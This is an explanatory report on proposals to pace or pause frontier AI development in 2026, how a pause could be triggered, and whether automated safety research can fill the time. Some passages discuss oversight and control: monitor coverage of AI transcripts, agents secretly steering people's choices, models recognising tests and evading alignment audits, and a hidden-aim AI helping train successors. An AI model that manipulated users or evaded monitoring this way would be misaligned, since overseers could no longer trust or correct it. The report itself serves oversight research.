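Pacing was even less well defined than pausing for most of 2026. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, supports the general idea of pacing and thinks a pause would probably be a blunder, because developers might resume from a worse position. But he complained on 18 November that no one knew what pacing meant or how to implement it. On 30 November the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI each published an answer.

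Amodei had already laid out three steps in September. In the first, every frontier company gives embedded evaluators continuing access to its work. Anthropic committed to this step on its own. In the second, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law is an obstacle. In the third, democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance. According to NDTV Profit, the international part has four increasingly ambitious levels: a ban on uses such as developing biological weapons, safety assessments before release, limits on self-improvement, and wider restrictions on pace. Amodei does not insist on taking the steps strictly in order.

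The November essay turns these steps into an outline for legislation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that companies can build AI safely. If Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, he writes, it would stop. He proposes a law for frontier companies only, with five principles, which Diario TI describes most fully:

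1. **Risk assessments.** A company assesses alignment, monitoring and security each time it begins to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and it reports serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators may block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk is unacceptable.
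3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company has to admit them.
4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** After training a significantly more capable model, a company waits 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future frontier models. Safety work is exempt, and a qualified agency may lengthen the wait.
5. **Pacing the frontier.** An agency sets capability thresholds. No company may train or deploy a model beyond a threshold unless its safety and security have improved to match.

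The fifth principle is closer to a pause than Amodei's language suggests. A company that cannot show that its safety measures have kept up has to stop at the threshold while others continue. If no company can show this, they all stop, which would be a conditional pause much like the legal version of *Coordinated Pausing*. How often that would happen depends on where the agency sets the thresholds and how much evidence it demands, and Amodei does not specify either.

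Amodei prefers capability thresholds to caps on compute. In the September essay, according to NDTV Profit, he argued that companies may find it easier to evade limits on training compute, or on the use of AI to improve AI, than an assessment of how a model behaves. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, takes the opposite view. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supports the first three principles but would rather cap the compute companies spend on AI research and development. He also thinks contested judgement calls about blocking models are unavoidable, given the state of risk assessment science.

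A cap slows a company whether or not anyone can tell that its model is dangerous, but it becomes less effective as algorithms improve. A threshold doesn't have this problem, because it applies to what the model can do, but it gives no protection if the tests miss a capability or the regulator accepts a weak argument for safety. With today's tests, a cap is safer for anyone whose main fear is that evaluators will overlook something.

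### How the waiting period works

A waiting period exempts safety work, so safety researchers have sole use of a company's best model until the period ends. If a company finishes a frontier model every 120 days, safety researchers have sole use of its best model half of the time with a 60-day wait, and about 12% of the time with a 14-day wait.

Anthropic has adopted the 14-day version as an experiment. For two weeks after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei acknowledges that this is far less than he wants the law to require. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*, he says that Anthropic may lengthen the period over time, and that even a short delay stops a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation. Anthropic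 announced the trial together with a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model.

What counts as a "significantly" more capable model is open to interpretation, so a company could improve its models in steps that each seem too small to trigger the rule. It could also keep training a model for months and use unfinished versions in the meantime, unless the law covered them. The exemption for safety research is also open to interpretation, because safety and capability research overlap. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself draws the line between forbidden capability work and permitted safety work.

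### Would fourteen days make a difference?

Olle Häggström, a mathematician who has long written about AI risk, thinks the trial is almost worthless. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the point at which Anthropic can no longer stop its AI, and that progress stops completely during each 14-day wait. The rule would then gain 84 days. He regards both assumptions as generous, and six generations as possibly a gross overestimate. With three generations, the gain would be 42 days.

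His assumption that progress stops is indeed too generous, because capability research continues with the older model. A simple calculation shows how much difference that makes. Suppose that the pace of progress is proportional to the quality of the best model that capability researchers may use. Without a waiting period, quality grows at a steady rate *g*. With a wait of *w* days, researchers always work with a model that is *w* days behind, and the growth rate falls to *h*, where

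*h* = *g* × e^(−*hw*)

The table gives the resulting doubling time for quality, first for a loop where it would otherwise be 120 days and then for a much faster loop. These starting speeds are illustrations, not forecasts.

| Waiting period | Doubling time, slower loop | Doubling time, faster loop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 120 days | 30 days |
| 14 days | 129 days | 39 days |
| 60 days | 157 days | 60 days |
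| 90 days | 172 days | 72 days |

In both loops the 14-day rule adds about nine days to each doubling, a slowdown of 8% in the slower loop and 29% in the faster one, so the rule matters more as self-improvement speeds up. A 60-day wait halves the speed of the faster loop. Amodei has this effect in mind when he compares the waiting period to a control rod, which damps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

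A more detailed model gives similar results. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, added the rule to the AI Futures Project's latest model of how AI might speed up its own development. A 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait delayed it by 126. The same waits would delay four doublings by 37 and 146 days in the slower loop above, and by 34 and 120 days in the faster loop.

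Lifland estimates the delay to two earlier milestones: an AI that fully automates AI research, and an AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. A 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the first by a median of about two weeks and the second by a median of about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. His estimates for the longer wait assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, which he calls generous. Lifland relies on the same project's modelling as Gould and Bostock, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two separate studies would be.

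Häggström is therefore right that the 14-day rule would gain only weeks, and on realistic assumptions it would gain fewer than he grants. His objection is weaker against the proposed law. By his own method, six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, which is within the extra "year or two" that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk. Judging by the models, the true gain would be closer to four months, and Gould and Bostock conclude that the current proposals would not provide the extra year.

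In the simple calculation, adding a full year over four doublings would require a longer waiting period, of about 170 to 245 days. Amodei's outline would allow this, since it lets the agency extend the initial period substantially. The length of the slowdown would then depend mainly on whether the agency used that power while companies were losing revenue and warning about China.

Häggström also objects on moral grounds. Anthropic will not adopt the longer wait unless its competitors have to do the same, but he thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever the others do. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading the November essay, he changed the 50 to 85. He wants the car to stop, and supports a unilateral halt intended to raise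 awareness.

Mowshowitz criticizes the reasoning behind such modest measures in his review of the November essay. He says Amodei asserts, without argument, that good operations and moderate caution can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz thinks this works in practice for most problems with today's systems, but he calls Anthropic's idea of best practice "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence. A few extra weeks per model may be enough to fix known faults in monitoring and security if Amodei is right, but researchers cannot count on finding a scientific breakthrough that quickly if alignment still needs one.

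Lifland expects that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international deal. He recommends pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiating. He would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing. He still considers Anthropic's trial worthwhile because it lets a company practise the technique before more depends on it.

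### Limits on how far AI may surpass people

OpenAI published its proposal a few hours after Amodei's. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They add that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its own future. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, sums up the design in two principles: AI companies would agree on shared limits that can loosen over time, and developers would have to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold.

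The second principle closely resembles Amodei's capability thresholds. The first has a different exit condition from the other designs. Mint's *'People must remain in control of future'* reports OpenAI's argument that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. Solving alignment would not be enough to remove the limit. People would also have to become more capable, or society would have to decide to accept a wider gap. Such a limit could last far longer than the safety research that Amodei wants to make time for.

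OpenAI suggests perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as the main shared measure of progress, alongside other evaluations. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), permission to pass the first threshold should depend mainly on whether people can still monitor what a developer's models do, which has become harder as the models have improved. Constantin points out that OpenAI's post does not say where the first threshold should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to a company that did not. Diario TI adds that the proposal relies on standards agreed between companies and gives government no specific role.

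Altman calls the proposal a "high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot. So far it is a commitment in principle, which a company could endorse without changing anything it does. OpenAI says it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. That is a good reason both to set shared limits and to name someone who would check compliance.

### The designs side by side

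The table treats the two parts of Amodei's proposed law separately, because they restrict different things.

| Design | Who takes part | What starts it | What stops | What may continue | Who checks | How long, and what ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Coordinated Pausing* | Frontier developers, ideally all | A model fails a test for dangerous capabilities | Training and deployment of that model and similar ones; related publications | Work on dissimilar models; investigation of the failed one | Nobody by default; an auditor or regulator in the stricter versions | No fixed term; ends at set safety thresholds |
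| Greenblatt, Plans A and B | Many states (A), or the US government and its companies (B) | Enough political will | Racing, to the extent that the time gained allows | Safety and security work | Governments | A long slowdown (A) or a shorter one (B) |
| Greenblatt, Plans C and D | The leading company (C), or a few of its staff (D) | The company's own decision (C); there is no slowdown in D | Some or all capability research (C) | Safety research | Nobody outside has to | Until the lead is spent (C) |
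| Scher and colleagues | The US and China first, then all states | The treaty takes effect | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP; research towards superintelligence | Use of existing models; smaller training runs | Coalition inspectors and national intelligence agencies | Possibly decades; until superintelligence can be built safely |
| Anthropic's June 2026 offer | Anthropic and its rivals | Rivals verifiably slow down or pause | Whatever the rivals also stop | Open to agreement | A verifier still to be found | While the others hold back too |
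| Amodei, waiting period | Frontier companies, by law | A company trains a significantly more capable model | Use of that model for capability research | Safety work; capability research with older models | A qualified agency and embedded evaluators | 60 to 90 days per model, which the agency may extend |
| Amodei, capability thresholds | Frontier companies, by law | A model reaches a threshold | Training or deployment beyond it | Development below it; safety work | A qualified agency and embedded evaluators | Until safety and security catch up |
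| Anthropic's trial | Anthropic alone | Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier | Use of that model for capability research | Safety work; capability research with older models | Anthropic, which also hosts embedded evaluators | 14 days per model |
| OpenAI | Frontier developers, by shared standards | A model reaches a threshold, with no first value given | Progress beyond it | Progress below it | Nobody named | Until the developer shows sufficient safeguards; limits loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve |

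## Could anyone tell that the point had been reached?

MIRI's treaty would take effect whatever AI could do at the time, but most of the other designs rely on someone noticing that AI has passed a certain stage. Companies and outside researchers now publish several measures of how much AI research is done by AI, how fast AI is progressing and how capable the models are. The figures rose steeply in 2026, but each has weaknesses as a trigger for a pause. In November, Anthropic and an outside researcher reached different conclusions about whether the company had passed its own threshold.

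### Automation arrives task by task

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, divides AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing ideas, building code and datasets, running experiments, analysing results and communicating them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorts the output of the company's own coding agents into these phases. The agents' output of every kind of work grew between January and August, but high-level planning remained a tiny fraction of the total. A company can therefore truthfully say both that AI writes nearly all its code and that people choose its research questions. A trigger for a pause has to specify which phases count and how much of each AI must be doing.

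In March 2025, Anthropic said it would add protections if a model could fully automate the role of an entry-level researcher, or if it sped up development too much, according to NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*. But research can accelerate a great deal before AI can do all of anyone's job, as METR (2026), a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, pointed out in its review of a risk report that Anthropic had published in February 2026. METR also judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the staff survey behind that conclusion was too small and too coarse.

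Because AI may take over capability research before safety research, a trigger also has to specify which one it tracks. If the gap were a year, a trigger tied to capability research would start the pause while people still did most of the safety work, so the pause would produce less safety research. Waiting until AI had taken over safety research too would allow a year of accelerating capabilities before the pause. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects such a gap. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, he thinks AI will help with alignment and monitoring, but probably not fast enough to match the possible acceleration in pretraining. Outsiders cannot measure the gap from Anthropic's and OpenAI's headline figures, because these cover AI research as a whole.

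### Counting the work that AI does

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads". It uses six automation levels, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction, while people make the decisions and put the parts together. At AL4, called "AI leads", AI completes most of the task from a general request, and people supervise, correct and approve the work.

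The index rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and Anthropic found no kind of research that Claude did fully autonomously. The August value still seems to be the latest, since *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), published in late November, cites it.

Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so if Claude misjudges its own contribution, the index will be wrong too. An average can also hide a closed loop, meaning a line of research in which AI leads every task, which is what a trigger is supposed to catch. Suppose a company has 20 equally large lines of research, and AI leads every task in one of them and 20% of the tasks in each of the others. The company would report 24%, the same as if AI led 24% of the tasks in every line. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want companies to report the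 level for each kind of task and to flag any line of research in which AI leads every kind.

OpenAI measures its progress by milestones. On 6 September 2026 it announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Fortune (2026) points out that OpenAI met this goal by its own metrics. The definition doesn't specify how often the system has to succeed or how much help it may have. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge its agents' work and found that success rates generally rose between January and July. But in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had to intervene at least once. The next milestone, an automated AI researcher, has a target date of March 2028.

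OpenAI also compares the hours its agents work with the hours its staff work. In mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every human workday, and Pistillo and colleagues report that the ratio was 5.7 by November. This ratio measures effort, so it rises whenever a company runs more agents, whether or not they find anything. OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, which comes to about 110,000 eight-hour workdays. The share of code that AI writes passed 90% at Anthropic by November, so it has little room left to rise, however much more of the research AI takes over.

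### Measuring the speed of progress

Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports that accompany its new models, currently set the threshold at the point where AI has caused a sustained doubling of the pace of progress. Checking this doesn't require counting tasks, but someone has to measure the pace, compare it with an earlier period and work out how much of the difference is due to AI.

METR tried to tell whether the point had been reached, using data and interviews that Anthropic provided over about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October 2026. It concluded, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Most of the public evidence comes from an index that combines benchmark scores. Since October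 2025 the index has grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, which includes the threshold of 2.

Kelvin Chan and Kaitlyn Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR warned the speed-up may apply only to well-specified tasks, which a computer can grade, and not to messier ones. The earlier scores might also understate Anthropic's past progress, which would make the recent growth look larger than it was.

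The phrase "caused by AI" also makes it harder to tell whether the threshold has been crossed. METR thinks AI is responsible for a majority of the speed-up, and it confidently rules out growth in training compute as the cause. Suppose the pace has exactly doubled and AI accounts for 60% of the increase. If the contributions simply add, AI alone has raised the pace to 1.6 times the old rate, which is below the threshold. At the same 60% share, the overall pace would have to reach about 2.7 times the old rate for AI alone to have doubled it. Anthropic could therefore accept all of METR's estimates and still maintain that it had not crossed the threshold.

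Something like this dispute began in November. Anthropic wrote in a filing for its stock market listing that it might soon meet its definition of dramatic acceleration. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who had read her colleagues' assessment, thought the company had already met it.

Human inventions can accelerate progress too. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration since 2023 in three of the four measures it examined, though it could not settle on a precise growth rate because several curves fitted the data well. The acceleration seemed to come from reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Their scores improved two to three times as fast as those of other models. A trigger based on speed alone could therefore fire because of a human invention, before AI was doing much of the research.

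Asking researchers how much AI helps them would not settle whether the point had been reached. Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR's estimate for overall progress is about a sixth of that. The two figures measure different things, since a faster researcher may still have to wait for compute, but people also misjudge their own speed. IBM's Japanese-language article *Does AI really make coding faster?* describes a 2025 trial in which METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on real tasks done by 16 experienced developers. They took 19% longer with AI but afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster. Today's tools are much better than the ones in the trial, but the result is a good reason not to use a survey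 as the trigger for a pause.

Code is easier to count, but it is hard to tell how much research progress it represents. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, applied several standard economic models to this figure. In all of them, coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's total output, assuming a line of code is worth as much as before. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

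### Measuring the models instead

A trigger could depend on what the models can do, regardless of who made them. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's best-known measure of this, the time horizon. METR timed skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and had AI models attempt the same ones. It then fitted a curve relating a model's chance of success to the time a person needs. The time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which that chance is 50%. It was about 110 minutes for o3, an OpenAI model from 2025.

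By May 2026, METR had estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned on its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* page that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Nobody could use these tasks to tell whether a model had passed a threshold of, say, 40 hours. METR can add longer tasks, but it must then find experts to spend a week or a month on each one to measure how long it takes.

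Pachocki's answer to benchmarks that wear out is perplexity. At each point in a text, a model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability. If it gave the token that actually came next the probability *q*ᵢ, then over *N* tokens

log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × Σ log *q*ᵢ

and lower is better. On 22 November 2026, Pachocki published OpenAI's values for a fixed sample of company code that the models had not seen in training, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* explains. The table adds the typical probability that a model with each score gives to the right token, calculated as a geometric mean and assuming natural logarithms.

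| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | Ability that OpenAI links to this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A 2026 model | 0.76 | 47% | Answers to long-standing mathematical questions |
| Models expected next | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Unknown |

Perplexity would be an attractive measure for the shared limits that OpenAI wants, because it works the same way whether people or AI did the research. For the same reason, it cannot show that AI has taken over the research. OpenAI's own perplexity scores improved much faster in 2026, but the company attributes this mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to automation.

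Pachocki lists four weaknesses himself, which Mint's *What is perplexity metric* sets out:

- Companies use different training and test data, so their scores are hard to compare.
- Perplexity does not correspond directly to any task that people care about.
- It misses progress made after pretraining. Step-by-step reasoning, for example, greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity.
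- No one knows the lowest possible score. As models approach it, small improvements in the score will represent ever larger gains in ability.

The last two are the most serious for a trigger. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same score, though they were released almost three years apart. A perplexity trigger would have missed most of the progress that turned chatbots into agents. Nobody knows the lowest possible score, either. If it is 0.50, a fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would remove 27% of the remaining reducible error, but if it is 0.65, the same fall would remove 64%. A limit set today could therefore be cautious or reckless.

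Microsoft's AI chief says companies' perplexity scores are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) contains a mathematical argument that a more accurate model can have worse perplexity, because the score also depends on how confident the model is. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of OpenAI's curve is partly an artefact of measurement. Perplexity could still be useful as one warning among several, especially within a single company that keeps its test data fixed.

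### When decisions pass from people to AI

Pistillo and colleagues, at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, look at who is in charge of the research. They use "handoff" for the process by which companies delegate AI research to AI agents, and they divide it into doing the work, reviewing it and making the decisions. They relied on company disclosures and some arithmetic of their own, and collected no new data.

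Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week. That is one to two in every thousand, so the total must be 50 to 100 million. People read about 50 of the flagged transcripts a week, or at most one in a million of the total. These figures cover only Anthropic's most-used internal platform. The monitors select what people see, so the 50 are far from a random sample, but if the monitors miss something, people are very unlikely to find it by chance.

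Companies have delegated decision-making less than any other part of AI development. People still set the broad direction of research and decide whether to begin a large training run or deploy a model. The executive summary of *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* cites the rise in Anthropic's index to 26% as evidence that companies increasingly delegate safety assessments and deployment decisions. The figure cannot support that claim, because people still supervise the work and approve the results at the "AI leads" level. Better evidence of delegation comes from an Anthropic project in which AI agents designed every experiment and people did little more than set the direction.

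The incentive to delegate more to AI is strong. Anthropic says that Claude spends about 80% of the time in its working sessions waiting for a human to respond. Removing that wait would make the work five times as fast if nothing else slowed it. People may also lose control of decisions that are formally still theirs. In one trial, participants' AI agents had secretly been told to favour one option, and participants chose that option 86% of the time.

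Pistillo and colleagues propose measures that would work better as a trigger than an average would. A company could list the decisions that only people may make, report every time an AI made one anyway, and disclose how much compute its agents can spend on experiments without approval. Inspectors could slip flawed proposals into the process and count how many the human approvers reject. An AI approving a large training run would be a much clearer event than an index passing 50%, but it would come very late, since AI might be doing almost all the research by then.

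### How far past the line?

Even a perfect measure takes time to apply. Suppose measured capability doubles every four months, roughly the pace that Pistillo and colleagues cite. Inspectors begin a check every three months, and each check takes two months. In the worst case, a model crosses the threshold just after one check begins. The next check begins three months later and produces a result two months after that, so the delay is five months. By then the best model's capability is 2^(5/4), or about 2.4, times the threshold. If the threshold is a time horizon of 40 hours, inspectors announce the crossing when the horizon is about 95 hours.

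| Check begins every | Time to complete it | Worst delay | Overshoot if capability doubles every 4 months | Overshoot if it doubles every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2 months | 5 months | 2.4 times | 5.7 times |
| 1 month | 1 month | 2 months | 1.4 times | 2 times |
| 1 week | 1 week | 2 weeks | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |

Two months is optimistic compared with METR's assessment, which used data gathered over 11 weeks. According to The Indian Express, the assessment covered three unreleased Anthropic models, two of which finished training during the assessment or shortly before it. Anthropic's index rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, so a five-month delay could have hidden most of the increase.

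The parties can allow for the delay by setting the trigger below the level they fear. With quarterly checks and a four-month doubling time, the trigger would have to be at about 42% of that level. If recursive self-improvement cuts the doubling time to two months, it would have to be at 18%. The parties would have to choose the figure before they knew how fast recursive self-improvement would proceed.

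### Who would declare it, and at what cost?

A frontier AI company is the first to know when its safety research has become automated, and it loses the most by disclosing it. Anthropic's current safety policy gives its chief executive, board and other senior figures a chance to veto big advances in capability, but the company can change the policy at any time. Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy depends mainly on trust.

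There is already some evidence that companies understate their progress. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR compared Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 with a private version and other internal data, and found that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration". This does not show that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone. Anthropic also invited METR in, which a company determined to hide its progress would be unlikely to do.

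Companies also have reasons to exaggerate. OpenAI announced its research intern as a goal achieved, and investors like to hear that research is speeding up. But if the same figures could be used to stop a company's training runs, its staff would have reason to rate borderline tasks lower. The line between AL3 and AL4 depends on whether someone gave "close direction" or merely "supervised", so a company could reclassify much of its work without lying outright.

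An outside evaluator has less reason to bias the result but depends on the company for access. METR takes no payment for its work, though companies give it free use of their models. Anthropic was allowed to redact anything in METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Pistillo and colleagues add that a planned check on how much compute Anthropic gives to safety work dropped out of the assessment midway. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

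His argument is reasonable, but it creates a problem for a coordinated pause, because the rivals who have to stop cannot examine the evidence for stopping. They would need an evaluator they all trust, which could see everything but would publish only its verdict. The evaluator would also need the same access to every company, and METR's assessment covered only Anthropic. Chan and colleagues find that current reporting rules either do not adequately cover the internal use of AI for research or do not specify what companies must report. They suggest that companies give governments and outside auditors standard indicators, such as the share of research contributions that come from AI and the rate at which algorithms become more efficient.

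A trigger that fires too early wastes much of the pause, because people still do most of the safety research, and it makes companies harder to persuade a second time. If the trigger fires too late, inspectors may no longer be able to assess the models. Pachocki expects current methods of auditing alignment to get worse as models become better at recognising tests. Standard alignment tests have already failed to distinguish some production models from ones that researchers had trained to be misaligned. A late trigger might also give an AI with hidden aims time to help train its successors.

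It makes sense to set the trigger low, because companies can resume training if they pause too early but may be unable to correct a pause that comes too late. To limit disruption from false alarms, the parties could use two thresholds, with the lower one triggering weekly checks and only the higher one stopping training. Inspectors could carry out weekly checks only if they already had access and knew the company's data, so evaluators would have to be embedded in companies before any of them crossed the lower threshold.

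## Would the time gained produce enough safety research?

A fairly small gain in safety would justify pausing for a while. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith weighs delay much as Bostrom does, but also counts the risk of existential catastrophe from causes other than AI, which he puts at about 0.1% a year. He estimates that another year of waiting would be worthwhile if it cut the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He expects reductions of that size to be easy to achieve for a few years, though perhaps not for decades.

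To end the pause safely, researchers would have to know how to make the next generation of models safe and have good evidence that they had succeeded. AI can already do some of this work quickly and cheaply, but mostly the parts that a computer can score.

### Repairing known faults

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents to train ten well-known faults out of small, openly available models, one fault at a time. The faults included deception, power seeking, hallucination, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and the researchers have close ties to Anthropic.

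For each fault, four agents first surveyed the published research. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, described it in a short paper before seeing any result, and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the trained model and posted the result where all five could see it. The rules forbade copying answers from a stronger model or training on test questions.

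The program used three to five tests per fault. On each test it measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the method had closed:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A model that rises from 0.5 to 0.8 has closed 60% of the gap. The program then took the geometric mean of these percentages across the tests, so a method that closed 60% on two tests and nothing on a third scored zero overall. It also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

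For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. The methods the team chose for further checks still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Improvements did not carry over when the agents had only one test to optimise. The repairs were also partial. In comparison runs on sycophancy, the complete set-up closed 23% to 29% of the gap.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each and covered seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, compared with $150 for a person.

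The comparison was uneven, though, because the agents' best result came from about 150 scored attempts per fault, while the researchers supplied about four ideas per fault and could not revise them. The scoring rule also disadvantages anyone working without feedback, because an idea that fails to improve a single test scores zero. On three of the seven faults, no human idea passed the capability check with a score above zero. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. They think the results support a division of labour in which people choose the tests, agents search for promising methods and people refine them.

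The agents mostly improved on known ideas. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used the same basic approach, which built on earlier published work. They did not seem to need people for this kind of search, since 30 runs that started from a researcher's idea did no better than 30 in which the agents chose their own direction.

This method needs a fault that somebody has already noticed, can measure, and can detect quickly. Five agents that split 150 methods between them, with half an hour of training for each method, need about 15 hours. If the fault appeared only after an agent had worked alone for three days, each trial would take three days and the same search would take 90 days, or half of a six-month pause. Chen and colleagues expect that alignment may progress more slowly than capabilities for this reason.

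### Research without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave Claude Opus 4.8 a much less defined task. Agents worked on the central questions of two papers that were not yet public, so that they could not look up the answers. Researchers who wrote the papers then graded the agents' work as conference reviewers would. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them, which is close to alignment research. The other was about detecting when the data given to a model no longer resemble the data it was built for. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and credit for chips.

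The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of eleven colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors.

The research was poor. The graders gave the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. David Africa, who reviewed the work on personas, called the experiments and choices of method "bizarre, and hard to understand". The agents had started with sensible hypotheses, similar to those the human authors first tried, but dropped the ambitious ones after small, weak experiments. The agent studying personas had set aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on an approach after five. AI reviewers spotted many of the flaws that the human graders later raised, but the agents added caveats to their papers instead of changing the research.

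Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and saw nearly all the same failures. Two questions are a very small sample, though. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Companies have since released stronger models. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about what AI will be able to do when a pause begins, but better evidence about which research skills are lagging.

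Much of the difference between the two experiments probably comes from the task, because both teams used Opus 4.8. In the first, people had already decided what to measure, and the agents could use a score to check whether each idea had worked. In the second, the agents had to decide what evidence would answer the question. Safety research contains both kinds of work, and nobody has measured the proportions. The part that still needs human judgement limits how much safety research a pause can produce, as the speed-up formula showed earlier.

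### Why safety results are hard to check

A pause could produce a lot of research and still leave people unsure what to believe. Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. They can check whether a clear measurement improved in what he calls "number-go-up" work, and use experiments, predictions and mathematics in normal science, such as physics or biology. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, they can do little except think about it, and they have a poor record of reaching agreement that way.

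Capability research includes plenty of work that can be judged by whether a metric improves. Carlsmith thinks much alignment research is normal science, which people can check fairly well, and some is conceptual. He proposes automating the normal science first and using it to find better ways to check the conceptual work.

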